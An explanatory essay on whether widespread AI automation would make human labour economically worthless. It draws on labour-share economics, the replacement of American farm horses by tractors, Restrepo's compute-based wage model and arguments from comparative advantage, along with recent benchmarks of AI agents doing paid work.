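# Would widespread automation make people economically worthless, or leave them working and living well with AI?

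## What the two visions claim, and three meanings of human worth

Most adults work for a living or depend on someone who does. For two centuries economists have argued about what happens to these people when machines can do the work instead. David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, first welcomed the machinery of the Industrial Revolution but later feared it would put workers out of a job. Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, retold this story in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He added that machines did take over the jobs Ricardo knew, yet in 2026 the employment rate among people of prime working age was higher than at any time except around 2000.

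Artificial intelligence has revived the argument because it may take over mental work as well as manual work, which would leave displaced workers with far fewer other jobs to move into. The extreme case is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means systems that can do all economically valuable work.

One group of writers expects human labour to lose its value if automation becomes widespread. The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, calculates that workers' share of national income would shrink towards zero. Philip Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, written with Patel, expects nearly everything to end up with the people who were richest when machines replaced workers, and with their heirs, unless governments tax capital heavily. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, warn that states and companies would lose their reason to invest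 in ordinary people.

Another group expects people to stay valuable. Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, argues that richer buyers will spend more on things they want from a person, such as teaching, care or a hand-stitched suit. David Autor and Neil Thompson, whose work Imas summarises, hold that AI will mostly change the price of expertise, raising pay in jobs where machines take the simple tasks and lowering it where they take the hard ones. Others hope for augmentation, the use of AI to raise what a person can do. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, reviews studies of professional writing and customer support in which AI raised workers' output, with larger gains for weaker or less experienced workers. All of these studies covered narrow tasks over short periods.

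The two groups disagree less than they seem to. Restrepo expects total wages to end up higher than before AGI, at least if computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. Imas grants that workers' share of income may well shrink. Much of the dispute comes from using "worthless" to mean three different bad outcomes.

### Price, power and standing

The plainest measure of a person's economic worth is the market wage for their work. That wage can stay above zero and still drop below the subsistence wage, the lowest on which a person can live. Drago and Laine quote the writer Matthew Barnett, who put the chance of such a drop at roughly one in three before 2045 and two in three before 2125.

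Bargaining power is a person's ability to make firms and governments take their wishes into account. Workers have it when their employer would lose something if they walked out. Citizens have it when a government needs their taxes, labour or votes. Drago and Laine argue that for most people, the capacity to do useful work is the main source of this power, and that the other sources have depended on it more than people realise.

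Standing is a person's rank in their own eyes and in other people's, and work supplies a lot of it. Ruan notes that a job gives people identity, company, status and a daily routine, and insists on separating the loss of paid tasks from the loss of valued roles. Restrepo also discusses standing at the end of an otherwise mathematical paper. He writes that workers today can feel that others would miss them if they stopped working, but that with AGI "we would not be missed."

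Any of these can decline while the others hold. A parent who leaves a salaried job to bring up children earns nothing for the work, but keeps the vote and usually the neighbours' respect. If a port bought standby cranes that could replace its dockers immediately at exactly their present cost, the dockers would keep their pay and others' respect that day, but their threat to strike would lose its force. A translator who moved to correcting machine drafts might keep her salary, union contract and leverage but no longer regard the result as her own, a loss that is harder to compensate.

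### The labour share, and why machines have so far raised wages

Most of the economic argument concerns price, which economists usually approach through the labour share, the fraction of national income paid to people for their work. The rest goes to the owners of land and capital. Capital is everything productive other than people and land, from a barber's scissors to a data centre.

Patel puts the labour share of income at about 60% and says it has stayed near that level for hundreds of years. Trammell says the capital share, which is the remainder, has moved between 20% and 40% in developed countries. Imas told Patel that he finds it very surprising that the labour share stayed so constant through industrialisation, and that some economists suspect an accounting error. Economists also disagree about whether the labour share has fallen in the past few decades.

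Trammell's explanation is that machines and workers have been complements, meaning that more machines made each worker more valuable. (They are substitutes when more machines make workers less needed.) In his example, a person with two hands gains a great deal from the first hammer and very little from the third. As the rich accumulate hammers, each new one earns less, while hands, now scarce, earn more. If doubling the stock of machines cuts the return on each by more than half, the owners as a group earn less than before, and the gain goes to workers. According to *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), industry made labour the bottleneck of production, and the average returns to labour grew to about twenty times what people need for subsistence.

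Thomas Piketty, the French economist whose *Capital in the Twenty-first Century* prompted Trammell's title, argues instead that capital has long been able to replace labour easily, so accumulation by the rich has always tended to widen inequality. The evidence favours Trammell. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies found that capital does not readily replace labour, at least in the United States. Among technologically advanced countries, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares, the reverse of what Piketty's view implies. Piketty's own evidence, as Trammell describes it, is limited to mid-twentieth-century Britain and France, where capital was unusually scarce and its share dipped rather than rising as Trammell's view would predict. Strict regulation of capital in those years could explain the dip.

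Trammell told Patel that there is reason to expect a break from the past now because, in a sense, nobody has fully automated anything yet. Even an automated factory depends on the people who built its machines and the people who built the parts for those machines. When everyone in the supply chain is counted, capital's share of the income from American computers and electronics is only around 50%. With good enough robots, a whole supply chain could run without people, and additional tools would no longer need workers to use them.

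In the industrial economy, output is Y = A·F(K, L), where A stands for technology, K for capital and L for labour. F is a rule under which each input becomes more useful as the other grows, so more capital raises wages. For an economy with AGI, *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* uses Y = A·F(K, L + M), where M stands for machines that can do a worker's job. Because L and M are added together, a worker and a machine are interchangeable and equally scarce. Building more K, such as power stations, still raises wages, but building more M lowers them, as a huge inflow of workers would, unless K or A grows fast enough to make up for it.

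The effect of automation on wages therefore depends on its speed. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model automation spreading through the economy's tasks at a steady rate and calculate what happens to wages in the long run. When the rate is low, wages keep growing, and somewhat faster automation makes them grow faster because it puts abundant capital to better use. Above a first threshold, the supply of capital cannot keep up with automation, and wage growth slows. Above a second, wages settle at a fixed level and labour's share of income goes to zero.

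### Why a collapsing share is not a collapsing wage

In that last outcome, the wage stops growing while everything else grows, but it does not disappear. People easily miss this difference when they hear that "the labour share goes to zero". Workers' total pay is the labour share multiplied by output, and output can rise by more than the share falls.

| Output | Labour share | Goes to workers | Goes to owners |
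|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 60 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 900 |
| 1,000 | 6% | 60 | 940 |
| 300 | 10% | 30 | 270 |

Forecasting wages requires forecasting growth as well as the labour share. If output is 100 and the labour share is 60%, workers get 60. If AI then raises output to 1,000 and cuts the share to 10%, they get 100, two-thirds more than before. With that tenfold growth, the share could fall to 6% before workers as a group lost anything. With only threefold growth, a 10% share would halve their income.

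These sums are totals, which can rise even as particular trades are ruined. It also matters what the workers can buy with their 100. Food and clothes may become very cheap. But the owners, who used to receive two-thirds as much as the workers, now receive nine times as much, and they will outbid everyone for whatever machines cannot make more of, such as the world's most beautiful beach, to use Trammell's example.

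Workers' bargaining power follows their share of output more closely than it follows their wage. If half of all workers stopped working in the first economy, output would fall from 100 to about 66 under the textbook Cobb–Douglas formula, which gives labour a constant 60% of output. In the second economy, output would fall from 1,000 to 950 if human work and machine work simply add up, as they do in the long run of Restrepo's model. Workers in the second economy therefore have less bargaining power, even though they earn more.

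### What the disagreement turns on

If there is still demand for human labour, because somebody needs a person for something or finds a person cheaper than the machine, people who lose one job can find another, possibly at lower pay. If not, workers could be replaced as working horses were when engines did the same job for less. Imas accepted the comparison as a fair test when he spoke to Patel. Buyers of transport cared about the journey, not the horse, so his view holds only if, in enough jobs, removing the person makes the product worth less to the buyer.

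People value status goods partly because others do not have them. Producing more of these goods cannot satisfy everyone who wants them, so spending on them need not level off as people get rich. Imas expects this demand to keep people spending money on human makers and performers. The money could as easily go to owners of beaches, or to machine-made luxuries that nobody has thought of yet, and both sides concede that they lack the data to say how much will go to each.

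The outcome also depends on the institutions that decide who owns the machines and who governs. In the earlier example, where owners receive 900, a labour share of 10% would matter little if every citizen held an equal stake in the machines. But about a quarter of Americans now have no wealth or owe more than they own, Trammell reports, and they would depend almost entirely on labour's share. Economic models are of little help here. Imas told Patel that neither his own models nor Trammell's include any politics.

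### How much paid work AI can do now

The most direct measure of how much paid work AI can do is the Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a test by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. It uses 240 finished projects, most of them from freelancers on Upwork, in fields such as architecture, video production and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. AI agents received the same briefs and files, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5% of the projects.

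By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Center's update of the index. Part of the rise came from the set-up, in which a second AI agent inspected each product as a demanding client would and sent it back for repairs. In November Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The figure had risen from one project in forty to about two in five in thirteen months.

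This does not mean that AI can do two-fifths of all paid work, because Mazeika and colleagues left out physical labour, projects that require dealing with the client, and work whose results take time to show. Their final set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. The index also contains relatively little of the programming and writing that AI was already good at, which lowers the figure.

Tests inside a single workplace show more modest results. The research group Epoch AI gave models some of its own regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them by the standards it applies to staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models met 65% of the requirements on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including Fable 5.2, and found that none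 met the standard for an employee. A model that does two-thirds of a task is very useful to a worker who can finish the rest, but not to an employer who wants to replace that worker, so results like these favour augmentation for now. The freelance market shows some signs of augmentation. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand was shifting between kinds of work and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. However, OpenAI sells these tools, and the budget per project doesn't measure how many projects clients no longer post.

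The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a large panel's forecasts, collected in April and May, of when broader automation might come. It defines AGI more narrowly than "all economically valuable work", as a system that beats a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming it arrives, the median expert's date was 2050, with one-in-four chances of 2039 or earlier and of later than 2065. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting, said 2047.

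These dates may be too late. The same panel forecast how long a software task AI would complete reliably by the end of 2026, and a model reached the experts' range before the survey closed. But the definition allows the system to cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour. An AI that met it at that price would be better than nearly every professional, but many employers would still find the professional cheaper.

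## The working horse: when an input earns less than its upkeep

Price also determined what happened to the American working horse. In 1910 farms in the United States had more than 24 million horses and mules, according to *Economic History of Tractors in the United States*. Farmers' only other sources of power were their own muscles and a few steam engines. *Farm Power and Farm Machines*, by Brodell, Strickler and Wallrabenstein, puts the number of tractors in January 1910 at about 1,000, excluding steam tractors.

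US farms had almost 26 million horses and mules in 1920, close to the peak. Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, a report for the US Department of Agriculture, found fewer than 3.4 million left in 1958. Tractors already outnumbered them in the 1954 farm census, which counted 4.7 million tractors and 4.1 million horses and mules (Southeast AgNet, 2026).

| Year | Horses and mules on farms | Tractors on farms |
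|---|---|---|
| 1910 | over 24 million | about 1,000 |
| 1920 | almost 26 million | 246,000 |
| 1940 | 14.5 million | about one for every four farms |
| 1954 | 4.1 million | 4.7 million |

The decline took about four decades and sped up over time. Csorba's figures imply a fall of about 3% a year between 1920 and 1940, 6% a year in the 1940s and 10% a year from 1950 to 1958. Tim H points out in *Learning (more) from horse employment history* (2025) that even in 1940, most farms had horses or mules and no tractor, and only 5% had a tractor and no work animals. The animals that remained in the 1950s did little work. In 1956 only about a third of farms used a horse or mule for even one day of farm work, and two-thirds of those used it for less than ten days that year.

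Olmstead and Rhode, in *Reshaping the Landscape* (2001), argue that farmers switched to tractors much faster than people generally think. They treat the switch as a problem of replacing old equipment. A farmer who has decided on tractors may still work the horses they already own, so a count of horses lags behind the decision.

### Why railways needed horses and tractors did not

In 1900, a forecaster had good reason to expect horses to stay in demand. The US horse population had grown during the age of steam, from 4.3 million in 1840 to 27.3 million in 1920 (Albrecht 2026, *You are not a horse*). Railways did eliminate some of the work horses did. The number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester fell from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. But trains could run only on rails, so horses were still needed to haul nearly everything they carried to and from the station.

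Ann Greene argues in *Horses at Work* that mechanisation increased the need for horses because it widened the range of tasks that required them. On farms, horses pulled the new mechanical reapers (Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia). Morris (2007) reports in *From Horse Power to Horsepower* that railway companies tended to own the largest fleets of horses in nineteenth-century cities, and that the number of teamsters, who drove the carts, rose by 328% in ten major American cities between 1870 and 1900, while the population rose by 105%.

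Unlike the locomotive, the internal combustion engine could also do the horse's work at either end of the line. It took over one job at a time. Cars first outnumbered horses on New York's streets in 1912, Morris reports, and lorries took over freight, the horse's last big urban job, in the 1920s. Horses lasted longer on farms because early tractors could do only some of the work. In 1915 the magazine *Prairie Farmer* told its readers that the tractor would relieve horses of heavy work, and a tractor company's sales booklet assured farmers that they would always need some horses for light jobs.

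This forecast of augmentation was roughly right for a time. Tractors first replaced horses on the heaviest machines, which needed a whole team, while horses kept pulling planters and cultivators. Then tractors improved. By 1956 horse-drawn planters sowed only about 12% of the corn and cotton acreage that farmers planted by machine. Demand for horses had risen while machines could do part of their work, but that was a poor guide to what would happen once machines could do nearly all of it. For the same reason, two centuries of rising wages under partial automation are weak evidence about what AGI would do to wages.

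### A ceiling below the cost of feed

Suppose a horse does work worth $3 a day and eats feed worth $2. Its owner keeps $1, which has to cover the purchase price, the stable and the care. Then a tractor arrives that does the same work for $1. Nobody will pay more than $1 for that work, however well the horse does it. The feed still costs $2, so the owner loses $1 every day the horse works, and he does not replace it when it dies.

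The slow start fits the same arithmetic. Suppose an early tractor does the work for 2.5 a day. A horse still earns 0.5 a day more than its feed costs, so its owner gains by keeping it at work. But if raising and housing a new horse costs the equivalent of 1 a day over its working life, raising one loses money. The number of horses then falls only as fast as the old ones die.

Cheaper feed could have saved the horse, and the price of hay did fall by half between 1910 and 1930, as tractors spread and fewer animals needed it. In the example, that brings feed down from 2 to 1, so a horse that earns 1 competing with the tractor would just cover its food. But a horse also needs a stable, a vet and some of the farmer's time. In the discussion below the essay, Tim H suggests that these other costs, which tractors did nothing to lower, may be the main reason horses stopped earning their upkeep. For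 people, the corresponding question is whether AGI would lower the cost of everything a person needs, including housing and land, as fast as it lowers the price of their work.

### From horses to people

The Nobel-winning economist Wassily Leontief did the most to make the horse a standard example in this debate. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), he used it to criticize output per worker as a statistic. As tractors replace horses, the harvest divided by the number of horses rises steadily. Output per worker can likewise look excellent in an industry that is getting rid of its workers.

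Leontief went further in a chapter for the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), which the blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reprinted. He argued that workers who lost jobs in one industry were no more certain to find them in another than horses from transport and farming were to find another use, disputing a common claim among economists. Lower wages could delay the machines, just as smaller rations of oats could have delayed the tractor, but tractors keep improving and a horse's rations can be cut only so far. He expected services to absorb displaced workers until services made up so much of the economy that the shift into them had to slow.

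When *Scientific American* published Leontief's essay on the subject in September 1982, US unemployment was above 10%, and he saw a chronic upward trend. But the rate was 5.5% or lower in several later periods, according to Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016). The computers of the 1980s and 1990s were more like railways than tractors. This is strong evidence against Leontief's forecast but much weaker evidence against his mechanism, which only starts to work when the machine can do the remaining jobs too.

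The economic historian Gregory Clark focused the comparison on wages in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007). The number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901, long after the Industrial Revolution, but fell below two million by 1924. Clark observed that there was always some wage at which all of them could have kept their jobs, but it did not cover their feed. A reader commenting on Bayesian Investor's review of the book, *Farewell to Alms* (2007), objected that horses can't retrain for many occupations and don't resist when their owners sell them to the glue factory. Later writers have mostly argued about those two points.

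### Fixed land and the subsistence wage

Matthew Barnett turned the comparison into an explicit argument about AGI in an essay for Epoch AI in early 2025. Workers and machines can multiply, he argues, but land and energy cannot multiply with them. The equation for an economy with AGI given earlier needs one more input to show this. Let W stand for land, or anything else that is essential and that investment cannot increase:

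Y = A·(L + M)^a · K^b · W^c, where a, b and c are positive and add up to 1.

In a competitive market the wage equals what one more worker adds to output, which here is a·Y/(L + M). Suppose that c is 0.1 and that capital and the combined number of workers and machines both grow a thousandfold. Because the amount of land stays the same, output grows only about 500-fold, and the wage halves unless technology, A, doubles. If they grow a millionfold, technology would have to quadruple to keep the wage where it was.

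Restrepo's more optimistic result for wages assumes no fixed input such as land. Barnett thinks that even with a fixed input, technology may well improve fast enough to keep wages from falling for many years, since AGI would do research as well as other work. But technology cannot improve forever. Growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, adding more machines will lower wages.

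In an economy with only human workers, subsistence sets a floor on wages. If wages fall below it, people starve, labour becomes scarcer and wages recover. With AGI, the floor is the cost of running a machine, which could be much lower than the cost of feeding a person. People could also be worse off than horses were when it comes to food. Tractors did not eat hay, so they made horses' food cheaper, but AGI would compete with people for land and energy. Barnett imagines a distant future in which competition from computers raises the price of farmland until a person's wage no longer buys enough food.

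The equation has no dates in it, and the limits of technology may be thousands of years away, so neither gives much support to Barnett's one-in-three chance of wages below subsistence by 2045. That guess depends more on his short-run argument that AGI could spread as fast as computer hardware, while factories and railways take much longer to build. Wages would then fall as too many workers, most of them artificial, shared too little equipment. This is plausible, but AGI might also speed up that construction. The long-run conclusion is stronger, provided that machines can replace people in everything.

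Barnett says he is forecasting wages, not welfare. People could live comfortably on investments, government payments or charity, and he is broadly optimistic that they will. But if they lost their wealth to expropriation or violent revolution, they might have no wage to fall back on.

### Which differences protect a wage

Unlike horses, people can use machines. Tabarrok (2025), in *What About the Horses?*, notes that farmers still earn a living although food has become very cheap, because a farmer with a tractor produces so much more. This ability to use machines has protected wages for two hundred years, and it will continue to do so as long as adding a person to a machine raises output enough.

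Tim H gives a small model of how that could end. Investors can spend money either on equipment for workers or on machines that need no workers. As those machines improve, investors shift money to them, and workers have less equipment. If capital's share in the human part of the economy is the traditional one-third, wages fall unless technology for assisting people improves at least a third as fast as technology for replacing them. If replacement technology improves by 10% a year, assistive technology has to improve by about 3.3%. If it improved by only 2%, wages would shrink by about 2% a year and halve in roughly 35 years.

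Tabarrok also argues that engines were nearly perfect substitutes for horses, about equally superior at every task, whereas AI is far better than people at some things and only slightly better at others. This unevenness leaves room for comparative advantage. He concedes that it doesn't guarantee people a living, because the things they make could become so cheap that producing more of them earns less. The history of tractors also counts against his claim about engines. Horses steer themselves, find their own food and reproduce, which no tractor has ever done, and early tractors were bad at light work. Readers of his essay also objected that machines can be made much faster than the workers they compete with. One reader estimated that a new human worker takes about 20 years and $300,000 to produce, and a new AI worker about 20 minutes.

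Horses also owned nothing. Ownership protects people's welfare, but it does little for wages unless the owners spend their income on other people's work. Leontief described a prosperous Iowa farm family that once worked 75 or 80 hours a week with a team of horses. Fifty years later, their labour earned them perhaps no more, or even less, but they lived much better on the income from their machines. Conversable Economist adds that roughly 90% of the family's neighbours had left farming, which Leontief did not mention.

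The vote works in a similar way. Leontief wrote that if horses could have joined the Republican or Democratic Party, Congress could have put the 20 million unemployed ones out to pasture. They would have been well fed without earning anything. Voters can go further and reserve certain jobs for people by law, and Barnett lists such rules among the things that might keep wages up. Such a wage lasts as long as the law does, and buyers pay for it through higher prices, so it is more like a pension than a market wage.

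People wanted horses almost entirely for their output, but buyers may want a person specifically. If they do, a machine is no substitute at any price, so this difference protects the wage itself. Albrecht relies on it when he asks what it would take for humans to become horses. Demand for human labour reaches zero only if no one's spending pays for human work anywhere in the supply chain. Suppose AI takes over 85% of the economy, and the other 15% of spending goes to things like elder care and live performance, where at least 30% of the money pays for human labour. Labour then still gets at least 4.5% of income.

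Wages have to stay high enough to live on, though, and continued demand for labour doesn't guarantee that, because demand for horses never reached zero either. If labour's share of output fell from 60% to 4.5%, output would have to grow more than thirteenfold for workers to earn as much in total as before. Even then, a few sought-after people might get most of the money.

Some demand for horses survived in jobs that, as Tim H observes, tend to require an actual horse, such as racing and pony rides. But there are few such jobs. In Csorba's 1956 survey, about 15% of the horses and mules on farms did no farm work and were either idle or used only for riding. These were fewer than 600,000 animals, compared with almost 26 million horses and mules on farms in 1920. The horse population fell with demand because farmers stopped breeding replacements and sold many of their remaining horses for dog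 and cat food. A human population would not shrink to match the number of jobs that require a human, so the people left over would have to compete for those jobs or live on something other than wages.

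## A model economy in which computers can do all work

Tractors limited what a horse's work was worth, and that limit fell below the price of feed. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo derives a similar limit on what people can earn, equal to the cost of having a computer do their work. This limit stays above zero however good AI becomes, because using a computer for one task has the opportunity cost of not using it for another.

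### Two premises and a definition of work

The first premise is that AGI arrives, meaning that people know how to do every kind of useful work with a finite amount of compute, the total calculating capacity available to run AI. Some work can still be too expensive to automate because of the compute it requires. The second premise is that compute is finite on any given day but grows without limit.

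For each kind of work, Restrepo writes

X = L + Q/α

X is the amount of that work done, for example hours of bookkeeping. L is the amount people do, and Q is the compute used for it. α is the compute needed to replace one unit of human work. If α is 50, 100 units of compute do as much as two units of human work. Before anyone knows how to automate the job, α is infinite and computers contribute nothing. Total output depends on the amount of each kind of work, with constant returns to scale, so doubling the amount of every kind doubles output.

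Physical work fits into the equation if computers control machines and Q includes the energy they use. Work that depends on social interaction is harder to fit in. Restrepo argues that enough compute can make up for the lack of a human touch. He imagines an AI therapist that knows the patient perfectly, never tires and is available at any hour. It might need a huge amount of compute, so α would be high but finite.

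The economists Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), whom the publisher invited to comment on the chapter, doubt in *Discussion* that computers could do all work. They point out that compute could hardly replace athletes, because human struggle is part of what spectators pay for. They also show that output can grow without limit even if computers can do only some tasks, provided those tasks are enough to sustain growth by themselves. Whether computers can do every task matters much more for wages, since a job that no amount of compute can replace (one with an infinite α) has no cap on its pay.

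Restrepo calls a type of work a bottleneck if the economy cannot grow forever unless the amount of that work also grows or its value rises without limit. His examples include producing energy, feeding people, advancing science and keeping order. Work is supplementary if the economy can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price stays within bounds. Crafts, hospitality, design, customer support and academic economics may be supplementary.

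Computers eventually take on every bottleneck job. If only people did one of these jobs, the amount of that work would stay the same while the rest of the economy grew, and its price would rise until it became worthwhile to use compute for it. People may keep doing the job alongside computers, but only supplementary work, which isn't essential to growth, can remain exclusively theirs. Restrepo thinks it possible that much of today's work is supplementary and that nobody will ever automate it, because compute will be more useful for problems like nuclear fusion.

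### Why output becomes a sum

Suppose an economy makes only delivered meals, and each meal takes one unit of cooking and one unit of delivery. Each of its ten workers can do one unit of either task per day. Without computers, five cook and five deliver, so they produce five meals a day, or half a meal per worker.

Now computers learn both jobs. Cooking a meal takes them 4 units of compute and delivering it takes 1, for a total of 5. With 1,000 units a day, the computers alone could produce 200 meals. The workers are most useful as cooks, because each cook frees 4 units of compute, while a courier would free only 1. Ten cooks free 40 units, enough for eight more meals, which raises output to 208. Each worker therefore adds 0.8 meals a day, and in a competitive market is paid that amount.

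The general argument has four steps:

1. Multiply the work equation by α, which gives αX = Q + αL. This measures everything that goes into a job in units of compute, and each worker counts as α units.
2. Add up all the jobs. As long as computers do part of every job, compute can move to wherever people are not, so only the total matters.
3. With constant returns, doubling this total doubles output. Output is therefore Y = A × (Q + the sum of αL), where Q now stands for all compute. A is the output that one unit of compute yields, which is 0.2 meals in the example.
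4. Workers save the most compute in the job with the highest α among those they can do. Their wage is A times that α.

The first section's equation for an AGI economy added people and machines (L + M) by assumption. Restrepo derives this sum from his two premises.

People in supplementary jobs earn less than it would cost to replace them with compute. If they earned more, somebody would automate the job. Their pay stays low because so many people are available for the work. Such jobs may let people keep working, but their wages would not keep rising indefinitely.

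If compute in the meal economy grows from 1,000 units to 100,000, output rises to 20,008 meals. The workers still get eight meals between them, so their share of income drops from 3.8% to 0.04%, although nobody's pay has fallen.

Wages can even rise forever while workers' share of income falls toward zero. In a second version of the model, computers also do scientific research, and the resulting technology multiplies the output of both workers and computers. If compute grows at rate g, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, then output grows in the long run at g × (1 + 1/β). Wages grow at g/β, because technology raises what each worker adds but the number of workers doesn't grow. For example, if compute grows by 10% a year and β is 2, output grows by 15% a year and wages by 5%.

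### The no-AGI zone

Restrepo also proves that the total wages of workers as a group end up at least as high as before AGI. Imagine that a representative 1% of workers move to a zone without AGI and produce things as they used to. With constant returns, they make 1% of what the old economy made. The AGI economy loses what they were contributing, which in a competitive market equals their wages. If they produced more in the zone than they had been earning, the move would raise total output. But competitive markets already maximize total output, so their wages must be at least what they could make in the zone. In the meal economy, a cook and a courier can always make one meal between them, so they would both turn down a job that paid less than half a meal.

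The proof fails if the zone needs some other scarce input, such as land. The cook needs a kitchen and would have to outbid the owners of the computers for the space. Restrepo acknowledges this and replies that AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it did not, his argument would still show that wages and rents combined cannot fall, which would protect a cook who owns the kitchen but not one who rents it.

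Restrepo's proof compares the AGI economy with one that has no computers at all, which is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to know what will happen to today's wages. Thompson and colleagues object that today's economy is already partly automated, and they find it unclear whether workers would gain from moving from there to full automation.

The meal economy supports them. Suppose computers learn to deliver first, and compute is plentiful. All ten workers become cooks, output rises to ten meals, and because delivery costs almost nothing, each worker earns nearly a whole meal. When computers then learn to cook, pay drops to 0.8 of a meal, which is still more than the original half. But if a meal took a hundred equally demanding steps, pay would rise a hundredfold as computers learned the first 99 and fall all the way back when they learned the last, so the proof is compatible with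 a 99% wage cut.

Thompson and colleagues also question whether workers would get as much as they contribute. If the owners of AI became rich enough to dominate politics, they might be able to arrange for workers to get less.

### Smooth and jagged transitions

Whether workers go through such a rise and fall depends on what is scarce during automation. If the recipes for automation come early and compute is scarce, firms automate a job only once there is enough compute to make it worthwhile, and total wages rise steadily. Within an occupation, computers first take over the tasks that need the least compute. Pay slips for a while as workers crowd into the remaining tasks, then recovers. Computers start on the last task only when pay has reached the cost of the compute that would replace the worker, so pay doesn't drop suddenly. In the meal economy, pay goes from 0.5 to 0.8 and never gets near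 1.

If compute is plentiful and the recipes for automating tasks arrive one by one, firms adopt each recipe as soon as it works, and the transition is uneven. Workers whose tasks nobody can automate yet may earn a large premium because their work limits the rest of production, but they lose it at once when computers can do the last of their tasks. Restrepo therefore considers helping workers share this risk a central policy problem. Thompson and colleagues expect a mixture, in which too little compute delays the automation of some tasks and inadequate algorithms delay that of others.

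### When computers would match human brains

In this model, labour's share of income cannot exceed people's share of all compute, where each person counts as the compute needed to replace them. Restrepo estimates that a brain performs between 10^15 and 10^18 operations a second, and all the world's computers together 10^21. Eight billion people would then perform between 8 × 10^24 and 8 × 10^27, or 8,000 to 8 million times as many as the computers. If the computers' total grew 2.5-fold a year, it would match the human total in roughly 10 to 17 years.

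At that point labour could still get up to half of all income. But at this rate compute grows tenfold every two and a half years, so labour's maximum share would fall to 9% after two and a half years and 1% after five. If compute ever reached 10^54 operations a second, which Restrepo cites as a long-run possibility, labour's share would be less than one part in 10^26.

Restrepo's figure of 10^21 is out of date. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that the AI chips sold so far are equivalent to more than 15 million Nvidia H100s, and The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) dates that data to January 2026. An H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 simple (8-bit) operations a second, so together these chips could do about 3 × 10^22, thirty times Restrepo's figure. With the same growth from that level, computers would match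 brains between 2032 and 2039.

A growth rate of 2.5-fold a year is realistic for now. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, total capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year it measured. Epoch AI also reports that the capacity of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023.

But it would have to continue for a long time. The chips that existed in January already drew more than 10 gigawatts, about twice the average consumption of New York City. Matching human brains would require about 270 times as much compute, even on the low estimate. At the same efficiency, that would use more power than 500 New York Cities. Chips will become more efficient, but perhaps not fast enough. Thompson and colleagues report that the price of a microprocessor of a given quality fell by 48% a year from 1994 to 2004, but by only 8% a year from 2008 to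 2013. The chips used for AI have kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits.

Counting operations is also a crude way to compare people with machines. The calculation assumes an AI needs as many operations as a brain to do the same work, and it includes infants and pensioners in the human total. The true α of a job depends on algorithms, which can improve quickly. Thompson and colleagues report that between 2014 and 2023 better algorithms improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have, while more efficient hardware contributed a factor of 45.

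Even with good algorithms, automation may cost more than human labor for a long time. Thompson and colleagues cite an analysis of tasks that computer vision could already do. The estimate was that people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

### What comparative advantage proves

The best-known argument that people will keep well-paid jobs starts from the fact that compute always has other uses. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2024) accepts that AI may become better than people at everything. He compares AI to a venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary but hires one anyway, because an hour spent on deals is worth more than an hour of typing letters.

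In Smith's example, a certain amount of compute can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor, whereas a human doctor produces $200. The same compute could produce $2,000 as an electrical engineer. Using it as a doctor would therefore produce $1,000 less, so the human sees the patient even though the AI is five times as productive at medicine. The human has a comparative advantage in medicine because she gives up less by practising it.

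The writer David Oks relies on the same principle. The blog post *David Oks isn’t worried about AI job loss* quotes him arguing that the important question is whether people and AI together produce more than AI alone, not whether AI can do a person's tasks.

If cooperation takes no time or resources, people still work, because their work raises output as long as compute is scarce and they can do anything useful. *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage*, a reply to Oks, points out that comparative advantage doesn't determine wages, the number of jobs or who gets the gains. The principle would hold even if people did only a few leftover tasks at a fraction of their present pay.

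The doctor's wage depends on prices, which Smith's example holds fixed. If more compute went into engineering, engineering would become cheaper relative to medicine until compute earned the same in both fields. AI would then do both jobs. The human doctor, who does a fifth as much medical work as that compute, would earn a fifth as much, or $200 if the compute earns $1,000 and $2 if it earns $10.

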